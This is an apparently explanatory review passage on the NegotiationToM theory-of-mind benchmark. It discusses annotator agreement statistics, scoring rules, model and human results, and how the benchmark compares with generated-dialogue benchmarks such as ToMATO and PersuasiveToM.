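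Part of the gap may also come from how kappa corrects for chance agreement. When a speaker has revealed only a favourite item, or only an unwanted one, Medium is labelled Not Given, so that label is probably more common for Medium than for the other two places. Suppose annotators match on 85% of texts for both High and Medium, and the three items are equally common among the remaining labels. Kappa is then 0.79 for High if 40% of its labels are Not Given, and 0.69 for Medium if 70% are. Raw agreement for each place would show whether annotators found the Medium item harder to identify.

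Annotators also agreed slightly more on beliefs (79.4% on average) than on desires (78.2%). Agreement on beliefs would probably be lower if the belief question required a further inference about what the partner had understood. The small difference fits the suspicion that annotators mostly answered the belief question by repeating the other speaker's ranking.

### From single places to whole rankings

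The benchmark counts a model's ranking as right only if all three places match the answer key, a method known as exact match. The comparable figure for annotators is how often two of them gave the same complete ranking, which can't be calculated from the six kappas.

Suppose two annotators agree on High for 88% of texts, on Medium for 80% and on Low for 84%. They could agree on the whole ranking for as few as 52% of texts, if their disagreements always fell on different texts, or as many as 80%, if the disagreements overlapped as much as possible. If every ranking were complete, with no Not Given labels, the range would narrow to between 76% and 80%, because two annotators who have both placed all three items can't disagree about just one place. With many partly filled rankings, agreement could be much lower.

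Researchers could measure agreement on whole rankings directly by treating each ranking as a single label. They could also use Krippendorff's alpha with a distance between rankings, so that food > water > firewood counts as closer to food > firewood > water than to firewood > water > food. Menzner and Leidner recommend a distance designed for the task whenever labels depend on one another, as places in a ranking do.

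### How many people labelled each text

Chan and colleagues recruited five graduate students, but they don't report how many of them labelled each text. Fleiss's kappa requires at least two labels per item, so some texts must have had more than one annotator. It is unclear whether the whole benchmark did, or only a sample they used to measure agreement. They combined three students' answers by majority vote, but those students were taking the finished test, not writing its answer key.

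They also don't explain how they settled disagreements. They could have taken a majority vote, asked the annotators to discuss the text or had a researcher decide. The method affects what an answer means. A majority vote gives the most common reading, even if it won by only three to two. Discussion may correct a mistake, but it may also lead the group to adopt the most confident person's reading.

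The kappas have no confidence intervals, which James considers essential for judging how precise an agreement figure is. The 2,380 texts provide less evidence than the same number of independent texts would, because they are overlapping pieces of 395 dialogues, and one disagreement can carry over into later rounds. A researcher could allow for this by repeatedly taking random samples of whole dialogues, recalculating kappa for each sample and reporting the range.

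### Agreement on intentions

The six kappas don't cover the intention labels, which Chan and colleagues converted from the strategy labels in CaSiNo. Chawla and colleagues measured agreement on those strategies by having three annotators label the same ten dialogues, which contained about 120 utterances, or 2.6% of the 4,615 they eventually labelled. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each strategy and an estimate of how many times it occurred in the ten dialogues, assuming it was as common there as in the full set.

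| CaSiNo strategy | Alpha | Expected cases in 120 utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Need | 0.89 | 11 |
| Small-Talk | 0.81 | 27 |
| No-Need | 0.77 | 5 |
| Elicit-Pref | 0.77 | 10 |
| Self-Need | 0.75 | 25 |
| Undervalue-Partner | 0.72 | 3 |
| Vouch-Fairness | 0.62 | 11 |
| Empathy | 0.42 | 7 |
| Coordination | 0.42 | 15 |

Undervalue-Partner has only about three cases, so its alpha is almost meaningless. Suppose three messages played down the partner's needs. Alpha would be 1 if all three annotators marked those messages and nothing else. It would fall to 0.87 if one annotator missed one message, to 0.71 if two of the messages were each missed by one annotator, and to 0.49 if all three were. The reported 0.72 is therefore about what two oversights in 360 yes-or-no judgements would produce. AC1 would have the opposite problem of changing too little, because it would still be 0.98 after all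 three oversights.

The low alpha for Coordination is harder to attribute to chance, since the sample probably had about 15 cases. Chawla and colleagues left Coordination and Empathy out of their own analysis because of these scores. NegotiationToM kept both, and in CaSiNo they account for 833 of 5,858 labels, or about one in seven.

There is a case for keeping the two labels, since offering a trade is one of the main things people do in a negotiation and a list of intentions without it would be odd. Removing that label would also leave many messages with no correct answer except No-Intention. But when a model disagrees with the key about Coordination, trained annotators may disagree there too. Chan and colleagues could have had new annotators label these messages again, or reported scores with and without the two labels.

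Chawla and colleagues report no alpha for Non-strategic, the label from which No-Intention is derived. Annotators used Non-strategic only when they found no strategy, so its reliability depends on that of all the other labels.

Most of the intention labels may each come from a single annotator. Chawla and colleagues write that three annotators independently labelled the 396 dialogues, which could mean that each labelled all of them or that they split them up. If all three had labelled every dialogue, there would have been little reason to measure agreement on only ten. Menzner and Leidner describe splitting up the remaining work after an agreement check as a normal way to save time and money.

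### Several labels on one message

Agreement is harder to define because an utterance can have several strategies at once. Menzner and Leidner treat each annotator's answer as a set of yes-or-no decisions, one for each possible label. Their measure, Multi-Label Agreement, is the share of these decisions on which two annotators match, including those where both leave a label out.

If one annotator marks a message as Self-Need and No-Need and another marks only Self-Need, they match on eight of the nine CaSiNo strategies, or 89%. If one marks a message as Coordination and the other marks nothing, they also match on eight of nine, although they disagree about whether the message has any strategy. Counting only the labels that at least one annotator used, and dividing the number they share by that total, gives 50% for the first message and 0% for the second.

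Long lists of labels make the problem worse. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, three people labelled four news sentences using a list of 31 types of bias. Raw agreement was 91%, but nobody used 20 of the types. Without those 20, raw agreement fell to 76% and AC1 fell from 0.90 to 0.65. A Fleiss-type chance-corrected coefficient was 0.23 either way, because it gives unused labels no weight.

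That coefficient is a weighted average of the coefficients for the individual labels. Each label is weighted by 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of items that have the label. Applying these weights to the CaSiNo alphas, with frequencies from the full set, gives a combined figure of about 0.70, which sounds acceptable. But Small-Talk contributes about 22% of the weight and Undervalue-Partner about 3%. The single figure would hide both the weakness of Coordination and how little anyone knows about the rare labels.

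### Resolving disagreement or keeping it

A benchmark with one correct answer per question needs a rule for combining labels. Majority voting gives every annotator equal weight, which is a poor choice if some are much more careful than others. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed estimating the correct labels and the annotators' reliability together. Their method starts with a rough guess at the correct labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each annotator gives each label when the guess is food, when it is water, and so on. It uses these error rates to calculate a new probability for each possible answer, then repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

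The result can overturn a majority. Suppose two annotators who are each right 60% of the time say that a speaker wants firewood most, and one who is right 90% of the time says food. If food and firewood are the only candidates and are equally likely beforehand, the probability of food is

(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) ÷ (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.8

The method never compares the annotators with an outside standard, so it can't detect a mistake they all share. If most of them treat a counter-offer as a full statement of preferences, the method will rate the one who answers Not Given as unreliable. It also assumes that each question has a single correct answer. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes the method as treating disagreement as a nuisance to remove. Many researchers now object that a split vote often means the text is open to more than one reading.

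Some researchers keep annotators' disagreement in the label. If three of five annotators put food first and two put firewood first, the label is 60% food and 40% firewood. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that keeping only the majority label teaches models to be overconfident about ambiguous cases. Simple methods seem to be enough for training. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* cites a large study in which models did better when trained on the full split, or on each annotator's label as a separate example, than when trained with more complex methods.

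Annotators may also differ in consistent ways. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) tests whether models can reproduce a particular person's pattern of decisions and explanations, which would be pointless if annotators disagreed only through carelessness. When labeling a negotiation, one annotator might habitually take offers at face value while another discounts them as tactics. The majority label would then depend on how many annotators of each kind the researchers recruited.

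Keeping the split in annotators' votes doesn't show why they disagreed. A three-to-two vote may come from an ambiguous message or from two tired students reading carelessly. Researchers could tell these apart by giving annotators the same text again some weeks later. Someone who read it carelessly may change their answer, while someone with a settled interpretation will probably repeat it. The percentages are also very rough with only five annotators.

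A benchmark can use annotator disagreement without having models predict exact percentages. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) evaluates models separately on items where annotators agreed and items where they did not. For NegotiationToM, a wrong answer on an item with a unanimous label would be good evidence that the model misread the conversation, but on a disputed item it might only show that the model chose the same answer as a minority of annotators. Separating the two kinds of item would require the individual annotators' labels as well as the final answer key.

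### Shared readings and private states

High agreement shows that the transcript supports a shared reading. That is nearly enough for the desire labels, which cover only expressed preferences. A speaker has probably expressed a preference for food if several careful readers independently conclude that food comes first for them. If the readers can't agree, there may be no single expressed preference for a model to identify.

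Agreement doesn't show that the speaker had the mental state the label describes. Five annotators could all agree that a camper who opens by asking for firewood wants it most, even if the camper's assigned top priority is food.

Speakers usually want to be understood, so agreement among annotators is still some evidence of what a speaker meant. A camper who needs water will normally say so clearly enough for annotators to follow, and if five of them read a message the same way, the partner probably did too. This argument is strong for plain statements of need but much weaker for bluffs and concessions, where the speaker may want to mislead the partner. It also assumes that annotators read messages as the partner did, even though, unlike the partner, they had no supplies at stake.

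The annotators' similarity is another reason for caution. James warns that experts with the same background can agree because they share a bias, and that simplified guidelines can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. The five graduate students all received feedback from the same researchers, so they may have shared a habit, such as ranking items by the quantities in an offer, that would raise kappa even if the rankings were wrong.

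A researcher could test whether agreement among annotators indicates speakers' preferences by comparing the annotators' choices for the top item in the last round of each dialogue with the assigned rankings. If unanimous choices matched the assigned top item 90% of the time and three-to-two choices only 55%, agreement would be a useful guide to what speakers privately wanted. If both matched about equally often, agreement would mainly reflect the annotators' shared habits. Beliefs and intentions can't be tested this way because CaSiNo has no independent record of either.

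## What models and people score on the negotiation questions

Chan and colleagues tested six language models from 2023 and three computer science graduate students on the NegotiationToM questions. The students matched the answer key far more often than any model did, but their score was 91% under one scoring rule and 44% under another.

### Four ways of scoring an answer

The desire and belief questions are scored by exact match, which gives no partial credit. In the third round of the printed dialogue, the correct answer for the first speaker's desire is food, water, firewood. A model that answers food, firewood, water gets the top item right but scores zero. If a speaker has asked only for firewood, the correct answer for the other two places is Not Given, and a model that fills them in scores zero even if its guesses match the speaker's assigned preferences.

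An utterance can have several intentions, so the intention score gives partial credit. It uses F1:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A hit is a label that appears in both the model's answer and the key. A false alarm appears only in the answer, and a miss appears only in the key. Micro F1 adds up the hits and errors for all nine intentions before applying the formula, so common intentions count most. Macro F1 applies the formula to each intention separately and averages the results, so a rare intention counts as much as a common one.

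| Message | Key | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build-Rapport | Build-Rapport |
| 2 | Describe-Need | Describe-Need, Build-Rapport |
| 3 | Describe-Need, Undermine-Requirements | Describe-Need |

In this invented example, the model has three hits, one false alarm and one miss, so its micro F1 is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. Its F1 scores are 67% for Build-Rapport, 100% for Describe-Need and 0% for Undermine-Requirements, which average to a macro F1 of 56%. It gives exactly the right set of intentions for only one message in three.

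The "All" score requires the desire, the belief and the complete set of intentions to be right for the same piece of conversation. In the example, the model could score only on the first message, however well it ranked the items. The consistency score requires every desire answer, or every belief answer, in a dialogue to be right. The average dialogue has about 12 desire questions, and one wrong answer means the whole dialogue doesn't count as consistent.

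### The 2024 results

The table gives each model's scores when the prompt ended with "let's think step by step". All figures are percentages.

| | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT | Claude 1.3 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | 16.15 | 30.34 | 28.45 | 44.63 | 50.13 | 63.29 | 91.14 |
| Belief | 18.21 | 24.23 | 21.00 | 37.18 | 40.52 | 58.18 | 91.14 |
| Intention, micro F1 | 24.20 | 30.57 | 36.71 | 31.12 | 39.93 | 34.90 | 83.75 |
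| Intention, macro F1 | 20.81 | 26.26 | 30.79 | 28.25 | 35.67 | 31.26 | 84.65 |
| All | 0.61 | 1.06 | 0.78 | 1.62 | 3.68 | 2.79 | 43.78 |
| Consistency, desire | 0.76 | 2.28 | 0.76 | 4.81 | 6.07 | 17.72 | 75.44 |
| Consistency, belief | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.52 | 4.05 | 14.18 | 75.44 |

GPT-4 was the best model on desire and belief, and Claude 2.1 was the best on intentions. The standard prompt required letter answers with no explanation. Letting models reason first raised Claude 1.3's desire score from 26.27% to 44.63%, but raised GPT-4's only from 62.77% to 63.29%. Worked examples did not reliably help, and adding four to the prompt lowered GPT-4's belief score from 57.62% to 52.08%.

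Some of these scores are close to what a program could get without reading the dialogue. Picking one of the four options at random for each of the three places would get a whole ranking right one time in 64, or 1.6%. Always answering Not Given would do much better, but Chan and colleagues do not report how often the correct answer is Not Given for all three places. If that were true of only the first round of every dialogue, the program would score about 17%, and if it were true of only the first two rounds, about 33%. The weaker models may therefore have done no better on desire and belief than a program that always gives the same answer.

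For intentions, the label counts from CaSiNo allow a closer estimate of the score from giving the same answer for every message. Always answering No-Intention would give a micro F1 of about 28%. Always choosing No-Intention, Describe-Need and Build-Rapport together would give between 36% and 39%, depending on how many messages had both of the need labels that Chan and colleagues merged. The best model scored 39.93%. The three-label answer contradicts itself, since a message with no clear intention can't also have two, but micro F1 does not penalise this.

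Macro F1 is more informative here. The three-label program would score only 13% to 15% on it, while Claude 2.1 scored 35.67%, so Claude was responding to the content of the messages.

### What the students' scores mean

Chan and colleagues had all three students answer each question and scored the majority answer, which removes mistakes that only one student made. If three people each got 82% of the rankings right and made their mistakes independently, their vote would be right about 91% of the time. Chan and colleagues describe no such vote for the models, and they ran the GPT models at a setting that adds randomness to the answers. A fairer comparison would be one student against one model answer, or a vote of three students against a vote of three model answers.

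They also do not say how many dialogues the students read. A consistency score of 75.44% could come from 298 of the 395 dialogues or from 43 of a sample of 57.

The students' vote differed from the answer key on about 9% of rankings, all of them in a quarter of the dialogues. If the dialogues were of similar length, the vote differed from the key on roughly 36% of the rankings in that quarter. Some of those dialogues may be ambiguous, and in others an early difference of interpretation may have carried over into later rounds. Either way, a model's errors there are weak evidence that it misunderstood the speakers. Reporting scores separately for the dialogues on which the students and the key fully agreed would give a cleaner test.

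The students' All score of 43.78% is mostly due to mistakes on the intention labels. They got both the desire and belief rankings right for at least 82% of utterances, which is the figure if no utterance had mistakes in both. If the All score is calculated per utterance, they must also have missed an intention or added a wrong one on at least 38% of utterances. Their micro F1 is much higher because it counts the intentions they got right on those utterances.

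This low ceiling comes partly from the metric, which counts an answer with one extra label as completely wrong, and partly from the labels. Some plain offers have no intention marked in the key, and the CaSiNo annotators often disagreed about Coordination and Empathy. The students' macro F1 of 84.65% is surprisingly high given that disagreement. They seem to have matched the key better than the original annotators matched one another, although the annotators' agreement figures come from only ten dialogues.

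The best of the 2023 models scored 3.68% on All, far below the 45% that would match the students. A score much higher than 45%, or a desire score well above 91%, might only mean that a model had learned the annotators' habits.

### The same questions in three layouts

Chan and colleagues also tested whether question layout matters. In the combined layout, which they used for the main results, one prompt asks about the High, Medium and Low items together. In the individual layout, a separate prompt asks about each item. In the ranking layout, the model picks a complete ranking from a numbered list of 22.

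| Layout | GPT-4, desire | GPT-4, belief | ChatGPT, desire | ChatGPT, belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 20.10 | 16.80 | 2.88 | 9.24 |
| Individual | 40.01 | 36.88 | 9.18 | 11.70 |
| Combined | 62.77 | 57.62 | 18.60 | 13.04 |

GPT-4's desire score varied by almost 43 points on the same dialogues and answer key. When the three questions were in separate prompts, it sometimes failed to work out the middle item by elimination. Seeing them together probably made it easier to give consistent answers.

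The ranking layout has its own problems. The options are letter codes, so the model has to translate a ranking such as "firewood, Not Given, Not Given" into "D,A,A". The printed belief prompt asks only for the high preference, although every option is a full ranking. One option in the printed desire prompt lists food as both the medium and the low preference. Random guessing among the 22 options would score 4.5%, and ChatGPT scored below that on desire. Trouble with the codes is a more likely explanation than an unusually poor understanding of what the campers want.

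A low score in one layout is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot infer what a speaker wants. Chan and colleagues treated the models fairly by using the most favourable of the three layouts for their main results, though a better one may exist.

Newer models may be less sensitive to layout. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested models trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They used standard psychological tests, including the Sally and Anne story, and wrote new stories based on the kinds of alteration Ullman used against GPT-3.5. The reasoning models were less affected by changes in the prompts and tasks. De Haan and colleagues think the models had become more reliable at finding the right answer rather than acquiring a new kind of reasoning about minds. Their study includes no negotiations,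 so it is unclear how far the 43-point range would shrink for reasoning models.

### Guessing items and choosing too many intentions

Chan and colleagues examined a sample of 1,000 responses to see what kinds of mistakes the models made. On desire and belief questions, every model's most common mistake was choosing the wrong items. In a typical case, a model named an item such as water when the speaker had revealed nothing and the right answer was Not Given. Most models made this mistake less often when they reasoned step by step.

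The prompt may encourage such guesses because it describes each item as having a High, Medium or Low priority for both speakers, which is true of the assigned preferences. A model might then guess the speaker's real ranking, although the correct answer depends only on what the dialogue supports. Guessing is still a mistake, and the small model that Cui and Lin trained also favoured particular rankings too early. But exact match penalises a premature guess as heavily as reversing a ranking that the speaker has stated outright.

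The models chose too many intentions. The wording may be partly responsible here too, because the prompt tells the model to select one or more "plausible intentions" for an utterance. Someone who says "I'd like some firewood to keep my dog warm" is describing a need, but could plausibly also be making conversation. The annotators used a stricter standard because they were looking for evident strategies.

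Scores vary widely by intention. The best F1 was 61.72% for Build-Rapport and 61.24% for Describe-Need, but only 17.32% for Undermine-Requirements. That intention is rare, so even a modest number of false positives can outnumber the correct detections.

Every model scored below the F1 of about 48% that always answering No-Intention would give on that label. Claude 1.3's F1 rose from 2.14% to 40.16% when the model reasoned step by step, while ChatGPT's fell from 12.20% to 2.16%. One likely reason for the low scores is that the answer key labels some offers and acceptances No-Intention, so a model that names their purpose gets a false positive for the label it chose and a false negative for No-Intention.

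### Newer models

Chan and colleagues tested ten models on 300 translated NegotiationToM items for XToM, a 2025 benchmark in five languages. The table shows exact-match scores on desire, then belief, for three of the strongest models. Qwen3 is the 235-billion-parameter version and was run with step-by-step prompting, while the other two used the standard prompt.

| | English | Chinese | German | French | Japanese |
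|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 66.67 / 63.33 | 58.79 / 54.14 | 64.17 / 61.33 | 56.83 / 55.17 | 56.50 / 52.33 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.50 / 62.83 | 57.76 / 52.59 | 63.67 / 57.33 | 62.50 / 52.17 | 55.17 / 52.00 |
| GPT-4o | 55.80 / 51.70 | 42.59 / 40.35 | 53.50 / 52.84 | 53.33 / 47.00 | 51.50 / 44.17 |

In English, all three had a micro F1 of 49% or 50% on intentions, about ten points above the best result from 2024. The best desire score rose by only about three points and the best belief score by about five.

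The 300 items seem to be about as hard as the full original benchmark. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, scored 18.17% on desire and 14.33% on belief, while an earlier version scored 18.60% and 13.04% on the original. It is therefore odd that GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 had. Step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-4o's English desire score from 55.80% to 52.30% but raised Qwen3's from 54.17% to 66.67%. These results suggest that the score depends on how a model handles the prompt and the answer key's conventions, as well as on how well it understands the speakers.

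The slow progress on desire and belief might mean that the inferences are hard, or that the models gave defensible answers that differ from the answer key. A researcher could find items where DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 gave the same ranking but the key has a different one, then ask new annotators to choose between the two rankings without telling them which is from the key. Chan and colleagues report no human scores for these items, and no All or consistency scores, so the remaining gap between models and people is unknown.

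The differences between languages are also hard to interpret. A model may understand Japanese less well than English, but even a correct translation can lose a hint, such as a hesitant "I think", that annotators relied on when they labeled the English dialogues.

No published NegotiationToM score appears to cover a frontier model from 2026. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on nine theory-of-mind benchmarks in October 2026. NegotiationToM was not one of the nine, although the paper cites it and shares its lead author as a contributor. In Hua and colleagues' work on CaSiNo, models had to infer the other side's private preferences rather than match readers' labels.

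Results on other kinds of conversation give little basis for guessing how models would score on the negotiation questions. *FANToM* is a benchmark of chats that people join and leave, so some of them miss information. In the English part of XToM, GPT-4o answered 54.1% of the FANToM belief questions correctly and DeepSeek R1 75.5%. A year later, *Mind the Perspective* (2026) reports up to 97.53% on a similar set, using a method that tracks each person's perspective. But in *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026), which covers attempts at persuasion, GPT-5 scored 70.91% on desire and 22.68% on belief. GPT-5, given a separate prompt, graded the free-text belief answers, so the low belief score may partly reflect the grading.

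Newer models do not always score higher. In the tests by Chung and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 70.9% over the nine benchmarks, slightly less than a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 (71.6%). The NegotiationToM scores from 2024 and 2025 therefore apply only to models from those years. Finding out how current models do would require running the test again.

### Why 2,380 texts are not 2,380 separate tests

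The 2,380 truncated dialogues are overlapping pieces of 395 negotiations, so the models' scores and the annotators' kappas are less precise than they would be if the dialogues were independent.

The consistency scores show that mistakes cluster within dialogues. GPT-4 got 63.29% of desire rankings right. If its answers were independent, it would get all six rounds of an average dialogue right about 6% of the time with one question per round, and less than 1% of the time with one question per speaker in each round. It got every round right in 17.72% of dialogues. Independent answers would give the students 57% and 33%, but they got every round right in 75.44% of dialogues.

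A standard formula estimates how many independent texts would be equally informative:

effective number = N ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

N is the number of texts, m is the number per dialogue (about six), and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two texts from the same dialogue. If ρ were 0, the effective number of texts would be the full 2,380, and the 95% margin of error on GPT-4's desire score would be about ±1.9 points. If ρ were 0.2, the effective number would be about 1,190 and the margin ±2.7 points. If ρ were 1, so that a model always got either all or none of a dialogue's texts right, the effective number would be 395 and the margin ±4.8 points.

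Researchers can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole dialogues, as they could for kappa. They draw 395 dialogues at random with replacement from the original 395, so some appear several times and others not at all. They keep every text from each dialogue they draw and calculate the score. They repeat this several thousand times, and the range of the middle 95% of the scores is the 95% confidence interval.

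As an extreme example, suppose a test has two dialogues of six texts each, and a model gets everything right in one and everything wrong in the other. Resampling the twelve texts separately would usually give a score fairly near 50%. Resampling the dialogues would give 0% a quarter of the time, 50% half the time and 100% a quarter of the time, which better reflects how uncertain a score from only two dialogues is.

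To compare two models, researchers should test both on the same sample of dialogues and record the difference in their scores. Some of the same dialogues will probably be hard for both models, and a paired comparison keeps that shared difficulty from adding noise to the difference. Chan and colleagues report no confidence intervals. GPT-4's half-point gain from step-by-step prompting could easily be chance, but a 43-point difference between layouts is too large to be.

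The XToM results are less precise. If the benchmark's 300 items are a random selection of the truncated dialogues, they come from only about 220 negotiations, so the 0.17-point gap between Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 on English desire questions is too small to show which model is better. The negotiations are not fully independent either, because the average CaSiNo participant took part in more than two.

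Recording which questions belong together makes this easier to check. Chung and colleagues grouped their 11,117 questions by shared story or source into 2,268 families. The 1,805 questions they took from FANToM belong to just 64 families.

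## Human dialogue compared with generated dialogue

Scores on NegotiationToM are hard to interpret because its dialogues come from CaSiNo, and nobody recorded what the campers in CaSiNo were thinking. Researchers who generate dialogue with language models can avoid this problem by generating the characters' thoughts too. Chan and colleagues still chose human conversation because they thought generated text often lets models reach the right answer through shortcuts.

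### Characters that write down their thoughts

In *ToMATO* (2025), Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues had language-model characters talk in pairs and write a thought before each message. They considered such thoughts hard to collect from people because of cost, loss of privacy and doubts about accuracy.

The generated dialogues used 160 scenarios from an existing collection, with five pairs of characters for each. Llama 3 70B played every character, each with a goal and a personality that its partner could not see. Before speaking, one character completed a sentence that began with words such as "I feel", and the other completed one that began "I think that he/she feels". These thoughts were in brackets so that software could delete them before the partner received the message.

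The deleted thoughts are the correct answers, and the wrong options are thoughts that the same character had at other points in the conversation. If Alice writes that she feels frustrated and Bob writes that Alice feels relieved, Bob has a false belief. A question entered the false-belief set only if GPT-4o mini and most of three human judges agreed that one character had misunderstood the other. The benchmark has 753 conversations and about 5,400 multiple-choice questions, including 806 about false beliefs.

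The table gives average accuracy over five kinds of mental state (belief, intention, desire, emotion and knowledge).

| | A character's own state | What the partner thinks it is | False beliefs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.8% | 86.9% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.7% | 73.4% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.8% | 69.5% | 62.0% |
| Choosing the option that shares most words with the question | 37.1% | 36.0% | 36.9% |

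These models are from 2024. Random guessing would score 25%. People also found questions about false beliefs harder, although each human average comes from only 160 questions. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that Llama models had an unfair advantage because a Llama model wrote the dialogues. GPT-4o mini may have had one too, since it helped filter the questions for quality.

It is less clear that hiding information caused the false beliefs. When the researchers hid the characters' thoughts, goals and personalities, human judges found a misunderstanding in 51% of 200 sampled cases. When they hid nothing, the figure was still 30.5%. A character that can read its partner's thoughts should rarely be wrong about them, so many of these cases probably have another cause. The model may not have used the partner's thought, or the two characters may have written about different parts of the situation.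 Still, people answered four in five of the false-belief questions correctly, so the conversations usually contain enough evidence to work out the recorded thought.

A story about fictional characters, such as Sally and Anne, can test theory of mind if it settles what they believe. Generated dialogue can do this even if the role-playing model has no beliefs of its own. A more serious concern is that the same model writes the thought and then the message, so the message may express the thought more fully than a person's would. People in the ThoughtTrace study left much of their dissatisfaction out of their messages, and nobody has checked whether Llama's characters hold back as much.

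### Persuasion with a known ending

*PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 525 conversations in which one character tries to persuade another to do something, such as touring a botanical garden instead of going shopping. The paper presents this as a test of real-life social interaction. However, the dialogues come from the DailyPersuasion dataset, which the paper's own review of earlier work lists among those synthesised with language models.

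Models also supplied many of the answers. Three graduate students labelled 25 dialogues, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled the rest after being given worked examples. The belief answers come from the tone that DailyPersuasion records for each message. If Alice sounds hesitant, the correct answer is that Bob believes she is hesitant. As in NegotiationToM, this leaves little room for one speaker to be wrong about the other.

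GPT-4o identified what the persuader wanted 98.75% of the time, but how willing the other character was only 50.10% of the time. People scored 100% and 84.62%. Yu and colleagues concluded that models have trouble following desires that change.

The plots of the dialogues may explain part of this result. The persuader wants the same thing throughout, so a program that always gave that answer would score close to 100% without reading the dialogue. The other character starts out wanting something else and ends by accepting or considering the proposal, so a message's position is a strong clue to the answer. Models made fewer mistakes about this character near the beginning and end than in the middle. That could be because wavering is hard to interpret, or because the models were guessing from the message's position. Testing a program that sees only the turn number could help separate these explanations,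 but Yu and colleagues did not do this.

### The case for human conversation

No author planned how the campsite negotiations would end, and participants could sometimes earn more by hiding a preference. Their language is also less predictable than generated dialogue. A language model could write the camper's remark about distrusting her husband's filter straws, but the person building the test would have to think to ask for it. Human conversation also includes vague answers, half-finished arguments and concessions that make little sense for someone trying to score well, all of which a model will encounter when it deals with people.

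The campers also wrote to get a good deal from a partner, not to give a later reader enough evidence to answer a question. This is why so many NegotiationToM labels are "Not Given" and the annotators sometimes had to guess.

| | NegotiationToM | ToMATO | PersuasiveToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of the dialogue | Paid participants | Llama 3 70B | Language model |
| Main source of the answers | Outside annotators | Thoughts written before each message | DeepSeek-V3 and labels from the source dataset |
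| Dialogues | 395 | 753 | 525 |
| Questions | About 13,800 | About 5,400 | About 19,000 |
| Separate set of false-belief questions | No | Yes, 806 | No |

### Whether human dialogue avoids shortcuts

Chan and colleagues are right that some generated tests have serious shortcuts. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) examines ExploreToM, a benchmark of generated stories that includes questions about which room or container something is in. Questions about rooms make up 58% of the benchmark, and choosing the only or most prominent room in the story is right 98% of the time. For the other 42%, choosing the last container mentioned is right 72% of the time. Together, these two rules score about 87% (0.58 × 98 + 0.42 × 72) without using any information about what the characters believe. Two similar rules score 75% on ToMi, the older set of template stories.

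But careful design can remove many of these cues from generated text. In ToMATO, a thought that is the right answer to one question can be a wrong option for another, so few words are much more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Shinoda and colleagues counted the words that appeared in right answers significantly more or less often than chance would predict. These words made up 1.16% of the vocabulary in ToMATO and 6.04% in ToMBench, whose stories people wrote. Such counts depend partly on the size of each benchmark, but they show that benchmarks written by people can also contain shortcuts.

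NegotiationToM has an obvious shortcut of its own, because speakers often say outright what they want. In one worked example, a speaker is asked which item they need most and replies, "I would love to have the Firewood the most." A model can answer the question about that speaker's top priority by matching "most" with "high". It still has to pick the right speaker and mark the other two priorities as Not Given, but the task is mainly reading comprehension.

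One possible defence is that understanding what people say they want is a normal part of theory of mind. Psychologists disagree about how people infer mental states, and some propose that they often go directly from visible cues to a conclusion. It may be legitimate for a model to do the same with a plain statement. However, its success would be little evidence of how it handles a hint, a bluff or a concession. Nobody has counted how many NegotiationToM answers rest on an outright statement. Annotators could mark those items so that researchers could report the scores on them separately.

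Surface patterns in these dialogues seem informative, because Chawla and colleagues' small RoBERTa model could usually identify the item a speaker was assigned to value most. But Cui and Lin's keyword rules did little better than guessing, so a short list of keywords does not capture those patterns.

### Changing the dialogue

The direct way to find a shortcut is to alter the text and check whether the answers change as they should. Chan and colleagues changed the layout of the questions and, in one experiment, added belief and desire labels to the prompt, but they did not remove or alter any of the dialogue. No published experiment appears to have done so for NegotiationToM.

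Such experiments would be simple to run. Researchers could ask the questions without any dialogue, which would show how much a model gains from habits such as answering Not Given. They could delete the sentence where a speaker asks for firewood. If nothing else in the conversation reveals that preference, the correct answer becomes Not Given, and a model that still answers firewood is guessing or repeating a memorized answer. They could also swap the names "agent 1" and "agent 2" throughout, which should swap the two speakers' rankings and change nothing else.

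Swapping the items in human dialogue is harder. Replacing "water" with "firewood" works in a bare offer, but it produces nonsense when the speaker has asked for water to take with medicine. Each edit also makes the dialogue less natural. Generated dialogue is more convenient because a researcher can change a character's goal and have the model regenerate the conversation.

Other benchmarks already include controls of this kind. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) pairs stories about people with equivalent stories about objects that somebody moves, which helps separate trouble reasoning about minds from trouble following events. *DialToM* (2026) has models predict what comes next without seeing the earlier conversation. In the FANToM part of XToM, Chan and colleagues found that models answered factual questions about a conversation much better than belief questions, so most of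 the belief errors were not misreadings. The negotiation part of XToM has no factual questions. Asking how many bottles of water the second speaker requested would fill this gap.

*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a test of reasoning about beliefs should stay difficult even after the model receives a full record of how the situation changed. For a negotiation, this record could list every request, refusal and offer. If models with this record answered almost perfectly, the hard part of NegotiationToM would be finding the relevant remarks, but if they still confused a concession with a preference, the hard part would be interpreting those remarks.

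### Testing for memorised conversations

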